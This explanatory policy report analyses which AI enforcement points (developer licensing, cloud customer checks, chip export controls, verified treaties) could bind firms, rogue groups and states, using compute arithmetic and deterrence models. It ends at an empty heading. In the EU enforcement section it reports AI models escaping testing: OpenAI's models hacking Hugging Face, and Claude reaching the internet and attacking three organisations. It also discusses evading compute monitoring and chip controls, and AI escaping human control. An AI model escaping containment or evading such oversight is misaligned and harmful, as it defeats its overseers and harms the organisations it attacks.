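# Which AI enforcement points bind firms, rogue groups and states

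## Three kinds of actor and four enforcement points

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Researchers, campaigners and some governments have proposed slowing or pausing the development of such models, for fear of catastrophic misuse or of systems that people can no longer control. Any such proposal contains a rule, such as a ban on training models above a certain size, that somebody must be able to enforce. An enforcement point, or chokepoint, is a place in AI development where one body can observe, refuse or stop an activity. Four recur in the literature: the developer's licence, the customer checks of cloud companies, the supply of AI chips, and treaties with inspection.

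The actors who might break the rules include companies with head offices and shareholders, clandestine groups in rented warehouses, and governments with their own armies. They have little in common except that they would all need chips.

### Why enforcement starts from chips

To train a model is to adjust its internal numbers, over and over, until it performs well on a mass of data. That takes skilled people, data, algorithms and a very large amount of arithmetic, which the field calls "compute". Most enforcement proposals aim at the arithmetic. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the standard argument for this choice, which rests on four properties. (Several of its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, a leading developer. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, disclose this in their summary and call a reader's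 suspicion "healthy".)

Compute is detectable because a frontier training cluster holds tens of thousands of specialised chips, in a data centre that can cover several football fields. The paper's example is an Amazon machine with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Compute is also excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop everyone else from using it, if necessary by cutting its power. Nobody can do that to a published algorithm, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. According to the paper, rules on access to information may burden law-abiding and domestic researchers while leaving law-breakers and foreigners unaffected.

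Third, compute is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and read their speed off a data sheet, while research talent has no comparable unit. Finally, few suppliers make the hardware. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

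The argument has known weaknesses. A data centre may sit underground or inside another industrial plant, and satellite images do not show which model runs there. Compute is also only a rough proxy for danger. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4-class models needed. The compute needed for a given capability also falls as algorithms improve.

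### From chips to FLOP and back

Legal rules count training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a chip, while inspectors and customs officers count chips. Comparing the two takes a conversion. The European Commission (2025) gives the official version in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act:

C = N × H × U × L

A training run uses C = N × H × U × L FLOP of compute, where N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, U is utilisation (the share of peak speed the chips achieve), and L is the length of the run in seconds.

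Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, supply realistic values. An H100 peaks at close to 10^15 FLOP per second in the common 16-bit number format. Language-model training usually achieves between 20% and 60% of peak, and a modern frontier run lasts two to four months. At 40% utilisation, one H100 does

10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day,

or about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. To reach that line in 100 days a developer needs 10^25 ÷ (3.5 × 10^21), or about 2,900 chips. On the power figures for the Amazon machine, they would draw between 3 and 4 megawatts before cooling.

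The number of chips needed rises in proportion to the FLOP, so 10^26 needs about 29,000 and 10^24 about 290. Utilisation matters less. The 10^25 run needs 5,800 chips at 20% utilisation and 1,900 at 60%. A developer willing to train for a full year could do the same run with about 800. The conversion can be checked against Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100s. Erben and colleagues put that run at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, using a separate method based on the model's size and the amount of training text. For those figures, the conversion gives a run of 67 days, which is inside the normal range.

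Three cautions apply to the formula. First, an H100 runs about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, and the Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so about 1,450 chips would be enough to cross the same threshold. Second, the formula leaves out much of the work behind the counted run. The Commission lets developers omit failed experiments and exploratory research, which can use a lot of computing. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Third, not every chip is an H100. Epoch AI converts other chips into "H100-equivalents" by comparing peak speeds, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million.

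### The four enforcement points

Under **developer licensing**, a government regulator acts on the company that builds the model. Full licensing requires a developer to get official approval before it trains or releases a model above a set size. Weaker forms require only reports or audits, and most laws in force are of this kind. The EU's law is among the stronger ones, though it does not require prior approval. From 2 August 2026 the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require safety measures, have the model recalled from the market, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The United States ordered developers in October 2023 to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and revoked the order in January 2025. Regulators rely heavily on what developers file. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari,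 2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical means of checking a declared training total.

**Cloud checks** require companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers are, as "know your customer" rules require of banks. These companies are well placed to do this because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and because five firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, as far as Epoch AI could track it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that a provider can probably tell a large training run from inference (the everyday running of a finished model) using the billing records and basic hardware-use data it already has, and can add up the run's compute. The provider cannot see which data a customer trains on, or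 whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without opening the customer's code and data.

Compute providers can refuse to supply computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that providers log all use against a verified identity, report suspicious activity, and deny large amounts of compute to anyone unverified. A company that runs its own data centre is not a provider's customer, so *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) leaves room to extend the same duties to large in-house computing.

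**Supply controls** act earlier, on the chips. A government with jurisdiction over a supplier limits who may buy, and may also try to track where the goods go. In the leading example, the US Commerce Department prohibited the sale of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organisations in October 2022 and restricted the machines for making such chips. It revised the rules a year later. Officials can see licence applications, sales and customs data, but they can see much less after the sale. Ansari notes that the controls by themselves provide no way to verify who ends up using a chip or to detect its diversion through a third country. Researchers have proposed registries and location checks built into the chips to fill that gap. Refusal works only at the point of sale or shipment, because revoking a licence does not disable chips that have already been diverted.

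A **verified treaty** is an agreement between states in which other parties check compliance through inspection, monitoring or intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the checking into three jobs: stopping monitored facilities from breaking the rule, ensuring that newly made chips go to monitored facilities, and finding hidden chips that could be used to break the rule. The tools range from resident inspectors and tamper-proof cameras to satellites and records of electricity use. The strictest designs would let inspectors keep the hardware at declared sites switched off. Inspectors have no such control over undeclared sites, so enforcement there depends on how other governments respond. The proposals are usually compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which, as Ansari points out, works with the consent of the states it inspects and cannot shut down a reactor remotely. In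 April 2026 he described the AI proposals as still conceptual or in early negotiation. The drafts differ widely even on how large a training run to forbid.

### The three actors

A **firm** is a company with assets, staff and customers that a court can reach. Epoch AI's median estimates of the largest firms' chip stocks at the end of 2025 range from about 615,000 H100-equivalents for SpaceXAI to 1.74 million for OpenAI, which has committed some $50 billion to compute for 2026. If OpenAI used its whole stock to train a single model for 100 days at 40% utilisation, it would perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, six hundred times the EU line, though roughly half of that capacity was serving users in 2025. A firm has no territory, so its buildings are always under some government, although it has a say in which. It keeps secrets badly because employees, landlords, auditors and customers all know something.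 A company that cheats on its reports is still a firm as long as a court can fine it.

A **rogue group** is a non-state group that ignores the law and has limited money, chips and staff. The law applies to it as much as to anyone, but a prosecutor has to find its members and then get hold of them, and the group may have picked a country whose authorities do not look or do not care. It does not control the territory it operates from and can lose access to it. Its main asset is secrecy, which is easier to keep because it has few people, a small electricity bill and no customers who expect a product. Its weakness is that it has to obtain every one of those 2,900 chips from somewhere.

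A **determined state** is a government willing to make large sacrifices to develop forbidden AI, openly or in secret. Most governments depend on trade and allies, so they might not go nearly that far. A determined state can tax, buy through intermediaries, take over the data centres on its soil, or build a chip industry. No foreign court can compel it, and it writes its own domestic law. It can turn inspectors away and, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, deny overflight to aircraft looking for hidden sites. Its intelligence services can also guard the project.

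Ansari sorts adversaries in nearly the same way, by what each could do to a chip with built-in enforcement features. Commercial actors would mostly exploit weak firmware or disguise their workloads. Well-resourced non-state groups could attack individual chips with tools already on the market. A state with a semiconductor laboratory could edit circuits one chip at a time, which does not scale to thousands of chips. It could also compromise chips at that scale by planting a backdoor at the factory.

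Some real cases will fall between these categories. If a government secretly orders a company to train a forbidden model, the company has the state's protection and should be classed with the state. A militant group funded by a friendly government has more chips and a safer location than the definition of a rogue group allows.

### What it means to bind

Enforcement binds an actor when it makes a violation impossible, or makes capture and punishment likely enough that the actor refrains. Denial removes the means of violation, as when a cloud company closes an account or an export office blocks a shipment, so the actor cannot train the model even if it wants to. Deterrence leaves the actor able to train the model but afraid to do so. It requires some chance of detection, a penalty, and an actor with something to lose. Denial requires none of these, but it has to block every route to the chips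 at once. It is also often partial, so an actor who cannot gather enough hardware this year may be able to in three years.

Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, make a related distinction between measures taken in advance and penalties imposed after the fact. They write that regulation mostly relies on penalties, and they would reserve prior restraint for harms too large to compensate for afterwards. A single enforcement point can both deny and deter. A licensing requirement denies access if chip sellers and cloud companies refuse to serve unlicensed customers, but it only deters if the sole consequence is a fine. Ansari's standard for chip security also combines the two. Tampering should cost commercial and non-state actors more than compliance would, but for states it need only leave evidence that an inspector can find.

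### The matching claim

A common claim is that licensing and cloud checks bind law-abiding firms, supply controls bind small groups, and verified treaties bind states. This implies twelve predictions, one for each pairing of actor and enforcement point. The table lists them as hypotheses to be tested, with the usual reason for each.

| Does it bind? (hypothesis) | Developer licensing | Cloud checks | Supply controls | Verified treaty |
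|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm** | Yes, by deterrence: it has assets and a business to lose | Yes, by denial: it rents its chips | Little: it is a lawful buyer | Only through its own government's laws |
| **Rogue group** | No: it never applies | No: it hides its identity or goes elsewhere | Yes, by denial: it cannot gather enough chips | Only through governments that police it |
| **Determined state** | No: it issues the licences | No: it runs its own data centres | No: it smuggles, seizes or makes chips | Yes, by deterrence: other states would detect and respond |

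A "yes" in the table can be correct even if there is a good deal of leakage. One smuggled crate of chips does not refute the "yes" for supply controls on rogue groups, but a group secretly assembling the roughly 2,900 chips needed for a forbidden run of 10^25 FLOP would. A "no" is wrong if that enforcement point alone has stopped an actor of that kind or delayed it long enough to matter.

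## Theory: how incentives and resources decide which control works

Most of the entries in the table follow from a calculation that economists have long applied to crime. Suppose an actor is considering a forbidden training run. Let G be its gain if the run succeeds, F the penalty if it fails, and p the chance that somebody catches the actor and stops the run. The actor expects to gain (1 − p)G and to lose pF, so a violation pays when

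(1 − p)G > pF.

The two sides are equal at the break-even chance

p = G / (G + F).

Enforcement deters a calculating actor if p is above this level but not if it is below. The numbers in the next table are invented, and only the ratio of G to F affects the result.

| Actor (invented numbers) | Gain G | Penalty F | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that risks a fine | 2 | 1.5 | 57% |
| The same firm, risking the loss of a market | 2 | 20 | 9% |
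| Rogue group | 2 | about 0 | about 100% |
| Determined state | 1,000 | 100 | 91% |

### What each actor has to lose

A firm is easy to deter if the penalty is large. If the units are billions of euros, the EU could fine a company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion at most €1.5 billion. For that fine to deter the company, a regulator would have to catch and stop 57% of violations, which is a lot for an office that relies on developers' own filings. If the penalty were exclusion from a market worth €20 billion, the figure would fall to 9%.

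The formula also assumes that a firm loses its gain when the regulator catches it. If the regulator can only fine the firm and the firm keeps its model, a violation pays whenever G > pF. With a gain of 2 and a fine of 1.5, it pays even if the regulator catches every violator. The Commission's power to have a model recalled may therefore matter more than its power to fine.

A rogue group has few assets for a court to seize, though members motivated by money may still fear prison. Members who expect never to be identified, or who don't care, behave as if F were zero. Only near-certain capture would deter them, so enforcement has to prevent them from getting the chips.

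For the state, an F of 100 might stand for sanctions and lost trade. These penalties are heavy but small next to a G of 1,000, so other governments would need a 91% chance of catching and stopping the project to deter it. If inspectors and spies have a 20% chance of stopping a project in any given year, they have a 49% chance of stopping it within three years and need almost eleven years to reach 91%. A 20% chance in the first year would be enough to deter the firm that fears losing its market.

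The state's G is the least certain number in the table. It is the difference between how the state fares if it cheats and how it fares if it complies, and both depend on what its leaders believe. If they think their own project has a 20% chance of escaping human control, at a loss of 2,000, their expected gain is 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 2,000 = 400, and the break-even chance falls to 80%. Leaders who put the chance of escape at one in three would expect no gain and would not need to be deterred.

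A state's incentive to cheat also depends on what it expects to happen if a rival wins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) is a game-theoretic study of a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task. One outcome in its model is a "safe loss", in which a rival wins but the player remains safe. A government that expects a safe loss has less reason to cheat than one that expects to be conquered. The study also describes a dispute about which game the states are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Some theorists argue that the race is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other does too. If they are right, inspection would mainly reassure states that already want to comply, and a much lower p might be enough.

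### What each actor can afford

The calculation so far assumes that the actor can make an attempt. Let C be the cost of an attempt and M the money the actor can raise. If C is greater than M, there will be no attempt, however large the prize. Cloud checks and supply controls both raise C by closing the cheapest routes to chips. Suppose a forbidden run costs 0.1 on the open market and 0.3 on the black market. A group with 0.2 to spend could afford only the open-market price, while a large firm or a state could afford either.

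Raising the cost of an attempt has little effect on actors who can afford it. An actor that spends C whether or not it succeeds breaks even at p = (G − C)/(G + F). For the state in the table, spending 50 on an attempt lowers the break-even chance from 91% to 86%, and spending 100 lowers it to 82%. Supply controls would change the state's decision only if they made its project impossible or delayed it for years.

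Denial can also change the costs it relies on. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's own chip development, while lenient ones let circumvention persist. A rogue group can't respond to a higher C by building a chip industry.

The matching claim follows from these quantities. A firm has a large F, so an ordinary chance of detection deters it. A rogue group has almost no F and a small M, so it can be stopped by denial but not by deterrence. A state has a large G and a large M, so other governments must be able to look inside its territory and stop what they find, or threaten it with a much larger F. If F were as large as G, a 50% chance of detection would be enough to deter the state. Supporters of verified treaties hope to raise p and F together.

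### How hard tampering should be

Ansari's standard for chips with built-in controls, such as a circuit that stops the chip from running without a valid licence, uses similar reasoning. Under it, tampering should cost firms and non-state groups more than compliance, but tampering by a state need only leave evidence.

Ansari thinks known techniques can handle the software attacks he expects from commercial actors. Nvidia's H100 already has some of the necessary protections, including a start-up check that its firmware is genuine. But Nvidia designed these features to protect cloud customers from one another, and they do not protect the chip from physical tampering.

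Ansari describes the well-resourced non-state groups as based in "permissive jurisdictions" and in possession of the chips. One published design gives each security circuit about 40,000 transistors. Ansari doubts that this is enough for the protections that long experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests are necessary.

The cost comparison suits firms better than it suits these groups, because a firm can choose between cheating and complying. A group that wants to train a forbidden model presumably could not get a licence at any price. The lock therefore holds against it only if defeating the lock costs more than the group can raise, or more than chips without a lock cost on the black market.

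Inspectors might find evidence of a state's tampering by cutting open sample chips, or by noticing that the chips on site don't match a registry. Such evidence helps other governments catch a violator but does not stop the training run, so its value depends on how those governments respond. Ansari judges that most of the hardware a treaty would need is not ready.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can be deterred from building a superintelligence without a verified treaty. According to the paper, great powers would sabotage a rival's project before it produced a superintelligence that could dominate them. If every government expects this, none will try to build one. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

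The threatened attacks escalate from covert interference with training to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research with no human involvement and designs its own successors. In the model, most of these attacks raise p, since rivals stop the project themselves. Only the most severe attacks, on targets unrelated to AI, add to F.

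For rogue actors, the three recommend non-proliferation, which includes keeping advanced chips out of their hands. The threat of sabotage is supposed to restrain states' intentions, while non-proliferation limits rogue actors' capabilities. This is close to the matching claim, except that the threat of sabotage replaces the treaty.

Advocates of deterrence and advocates of treaties disagree less than they seem to. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a treaty ineffective if it has neither verification nor force behind it, but they also want inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty and that "more stable forms include verification and enforcement". They think states will not accept inspectors without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage gives them one. Some treaty advocates also rely on force.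 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI, wrote that its members should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules.

### Would the threat work?

Critics have attacked almost every part of the plan. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests it against seven conditions for deterrence. A state must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the red line, and its rivals must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The rivals must also be able and willing to carry out their threat. The threatened harm must outweigh the gain from crossing the line, and the state must take both into account when it decides.

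Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. A developer can return to a saved copy of the model after an attack on a training run, and even the Stuxnet worm probably damaged only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he had seen, which he admits are a limited sample, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly. Such delays reduce G more than they raise p. If a state values the prize 10% less for each year of waiting, a one-year setback lowers G from 1,000 to 900 and the break-even chance only from 91% to 90%. The loss would be much greater in a close race, where a one-year delay could let a rival win the prize.

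Hendrycks and Khoja accept, for the sake of argument, that a state might keep racing regardless. They reply that each attack would still show how far its rivals were willing to go, and that the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project at the expense of research. They do not believe a state that expected this would persist. They may be right, but nobody has tested this belief, and if it is wrong, MAIM slows a determined state but does not bind it.

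Rivals may also struggle to see each other's progress. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI capabilities improve by small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. Abecassis adds that a recursion might finish before a rival had noticed it and responded. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that a rival can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms can matter as much. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 surprised senior officials in Washington because it needed much less hardware than American frontier models.

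Arnold also worries about false alarms. A government might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. Suppose, in the model, that a state which obeys the rule still has a chance q of being wrongly penalized. Breaking the rule is then worthwhile whenever p is below (G + qF)/(G + F). If F and G are both 1,000, a q of 30% raises the break-even chance from 50% to 65%. The effect is small when F is a modest fine and large when F is a war, so false alarms do the most harm to deterrence that relies on the heaviest threats.

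Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion lasting months or years, which leaves time to act, and that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tried to find out. The comparison is imperfect because a country would notice its power grid going down but might not notice a rival's research programme speeding up. MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at chip fabrication or large concentrations of chips, which outsiders can monitor more easily. That would turn MAIM into a forcible version of supply controls and delay some of the benefits of AI.

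The threat also depends on whether anyone would dare to carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney note that the attacker has to fear retaliation too, since the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are much easier to attack. They say that frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months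 or years. The two sides seem to disagree partly about whether the attacker has to cripple one project or a whole country's AI industry.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the contrast with nuclear weapons into a formula. A nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is a fixed cost. This is the violation model again, solved for the gain, with π in place of 1 − p and D in place of F. With a 10% chance of success, no fixed cost and a D of 1,000, the prize would have to be worth more than 9,000. In a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), on this argument, nothing plays the part of D. A winner in control of its system would dominate the loser too completely for the loser to strike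 back. A winner that lost control would bring ruin on both, so holding back does not keep a state safe.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this kind of comparison applies the wrong standard. They say MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because the attack comes before the project is finished, or on attribution, because the fear of sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who would carry it out. They also argue that the danger of war comes from the race itself and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. This last point is fair, but it doesn't show that adding open threats makes the race safer.

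If governments believe superintelligence promises world domination, G is enormous and the state building it is very hard to deter, but its rivals also have strong reason to strike. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers total power. Rivals would then be unlikely to start a war over a data centre, but they might not need to, because a smaller G makes the state easier to deter. With G at 200 and F still at 100, the break-even chance is 67% instead of 91%. MAIM is least likely to work when one government is convinced that it is about to gain total power and the others are unconvinced that anything unusual is happening. Wildeford and Delaney think it possible that China would fail to foresee an American breakthrough, or America a Chinese one.

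Some critics would not try to stop the rival at all. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the United States to hide, disperse and harden parts of its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, rely on resilience too in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, and aim to avoid disrupting American progress. Neither plan limits the pace of development, and hidden or dispersed data centres would make any later limit harder to verify. The plans might also make sabotage cruder. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and covert interference, deterrence would rest on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. The dispute was still open in October 2026, when *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cited MIRI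 and Hendrycks and colleagues as holding different views.

### Actors that fit two categories

The model sorts actors by what they stand to gain, what they can lose and what they can spend. Legal status is only a rough guide to these factors, and it is misleading for at least three kinds of actor.

A state-backed firm may have much less to lose than its accounts show. Arnold notes that leading Chinese AI companies must assist their government at any time. A government that wants a forbidden model can keep investigators away and reimburse the fine, which raises the firm's break-even chance from 57% to 100%. It could even compensate the firm for losing a foreign market worth 20, which is little to a state with a G of 1,000. Backing can also be passive. Abecassis suggests that a government may let its companies forge ahead because it fears that any intervention would hurt its chances of winning.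 Those companies would not need secret protection.

Groups that a state shelters are hard to reach for similar reasons. Police who don't look for them lower p, and money from the host raises M, perhaps above the cost that supply controls impose. But other governments can threaten the host's trade and territory, which adds an F that the group alone lacked. How much that helps depends on the host. Hendrycks and colleagues count small pariah states as rogue actors, which fits the model. A poor and isolated government may want the prize badly and have little left to lose, but be unable to pay for a chip industry. Denial could then bind it as it binds a group.

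States can also buy chips or rent computing power through front companies. Deterrence is weak here because the seller sees an ordinary customer and any fine falls on a shell company with no assets. Denial is more likely to work, because a state usually uses a front to get something that foreigners control. Ansari describes customer checks that would cover a company's real owners, key staff and stated purpose. If the seller discovers who the customer is and refuses the order, a cloud check or a supply control has obstructed a state, contrary to two of the "no" entries in the table of hypotheses. These controls can obstruct a state only while it still needs foreign chips.

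## Legal records and tests: developer rules and cloud checks on firms

As of December 2026, no European or American rule requires frontier developers to get a licence for a training run, whatever its size. The laws mostly apply once a company brings its model to market, and they demand documents, tests and accident reports. So nobody has yet tested the first "yes" in the table of hypotheses, that licensing deters firms. Some evidence shows how firms behave under weaker duties and under their own promises.

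### The European line at 10^25 FLOP

Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientists. It must also change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, which may be soon. According to Ansari, the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, and the Act has no formula for raising the threshold to match. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26. If compute kept doubling every six months, it would grow by the same factor of ten in about 20 months.

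Developers above the line must test their models against attack and misuse, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic account of the Act's first months of enforcement, notes that publishing the model under an open licence does not lift these duties. Under Article 52, the developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the line, or of learning that it will. The developer does not have to wait for a reply.

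A larger limit is that the Act regulates models on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide by an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach that market. A firm that trained a model with 10^27 FLOP and used it only inside its laboratory might therefore have no obligations to the Commission. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

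### The Commission's first requests

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Under *Article 92* (European Commission edition), it can call in outside experts to evaluate a model and ask for access to the source code. *Article 93* (same edition) leaves considerable room to negotiate before a recall. The AI Office, the Commission's department for these rules, may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

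The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions, on safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined the AI Office's informal talks. According to Arab48, Chinese companies were among the recipients. The requests are not accusations, but companies can be fined for false or incomplete answers.

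The requests about training data are the most informative about how firms behave. The duty to publish a summary had applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring it, and more than 30 companies published nothing. Some of them may have had a lawful reason, since models on the market before that date have a transition period. But the best-known developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, all signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. They also had the most to lose if the Commission later scrutinised them. This fits the deterrence model, in which firms comply early if they have a valuable market at stake and wait if they expect no penalty.

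Accidents presented a harder case. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As far as the public record shows, the Commission had not by then fined a frontier developer under these powers or had a model recalled.

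Whether it could do so here is in dispute. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers contest the Act's reach, and that some argue it does not cover a model still in testing. According to a Commission official cited in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but they start to apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could instead be treated as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

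On the official's reading, the Act applies to an unreleased model only after it has done damage outside the laboratory. That may be a sensible way to regulate products, but a limit on frontier training has to work before or during the run. The Commission could still deter a firm that expects to sell its model in Europe. It has much less leverage over a firm that values the model mainly for in-house use, such as speeding up its own research.

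### American laws and promises

Executive Order 14110, the American order of October 2023 on reporting large training runs, also required reports on any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with fast internal networking, and called for cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers. A peak of 10^20 operations per second takes about 100,000 H100s, but a run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which developers had to report, needs only about 29,000 for 100 days. A cloud company could therefore have hosted such a run without having to report the cluster.

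Ansari concludes from the order that reporting by cloud companies is workable, which seems generous. The order was revoked after less than fifteen months, when the Commerce Department had proposed the customer checks but not finalized them. Ansari also concedes that nobody tested how accurate or complete the reports would be if a company had something to hide.

Some states have since passed their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting time to 72 hours. Illinois also has a frontier AI law. No state requires developers to get permission before training a model. The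 fines are also small, at up to $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. A developer that expected to gain $1 billion from a violation in California would be fined at most a thousandth of that, even if it were certain to be caught, though the bad publicity might cost it more than the fine.

At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). No court can enforce the accord. Auditors may make it more likely that someone notices a broken promise, but the company would face no legal penalty.

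Anthropic's history suggests that such promises can weaken under competition. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

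A calculation with invented numbers shows why a company that takes the danger seriously might do this. Suppose five firms each add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and each values avoiding it at 1,000. A firm that pauses alone gains 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 in safety, so the pause isn't worth it if the firm loses 50 in customers, staff and investment to the other four. If all five pause, each gains 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 and loses no customers to a rival that carried on, so the same firm would want the pause. A firm with a large lead can also pause for a while without losing its place, which is roughly the exception that Anthropic kept.

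One company's decision does not prove that every voluntary limit will fail. A delay of a few weeks after an accident is a much smaller burden than an open-ended pause, and Anthropic may also have had other reasons, such as a different view of the risk. But the pledge lapsed before it had led to a long halt, and no outside body had the authority to hold Anthropic to it. A licence would impose the same limit on every firm under one government and so remove the disadvantage of going first. It would not bind competitors abroad unless their governments adopted the same limit.

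Without licences, cloud companies and chip sellers have no list of approved developers to check a customer against. They can look for suspicious customers or very large jobs, but they need a way to recognise them.

### Recognising a training run from outside

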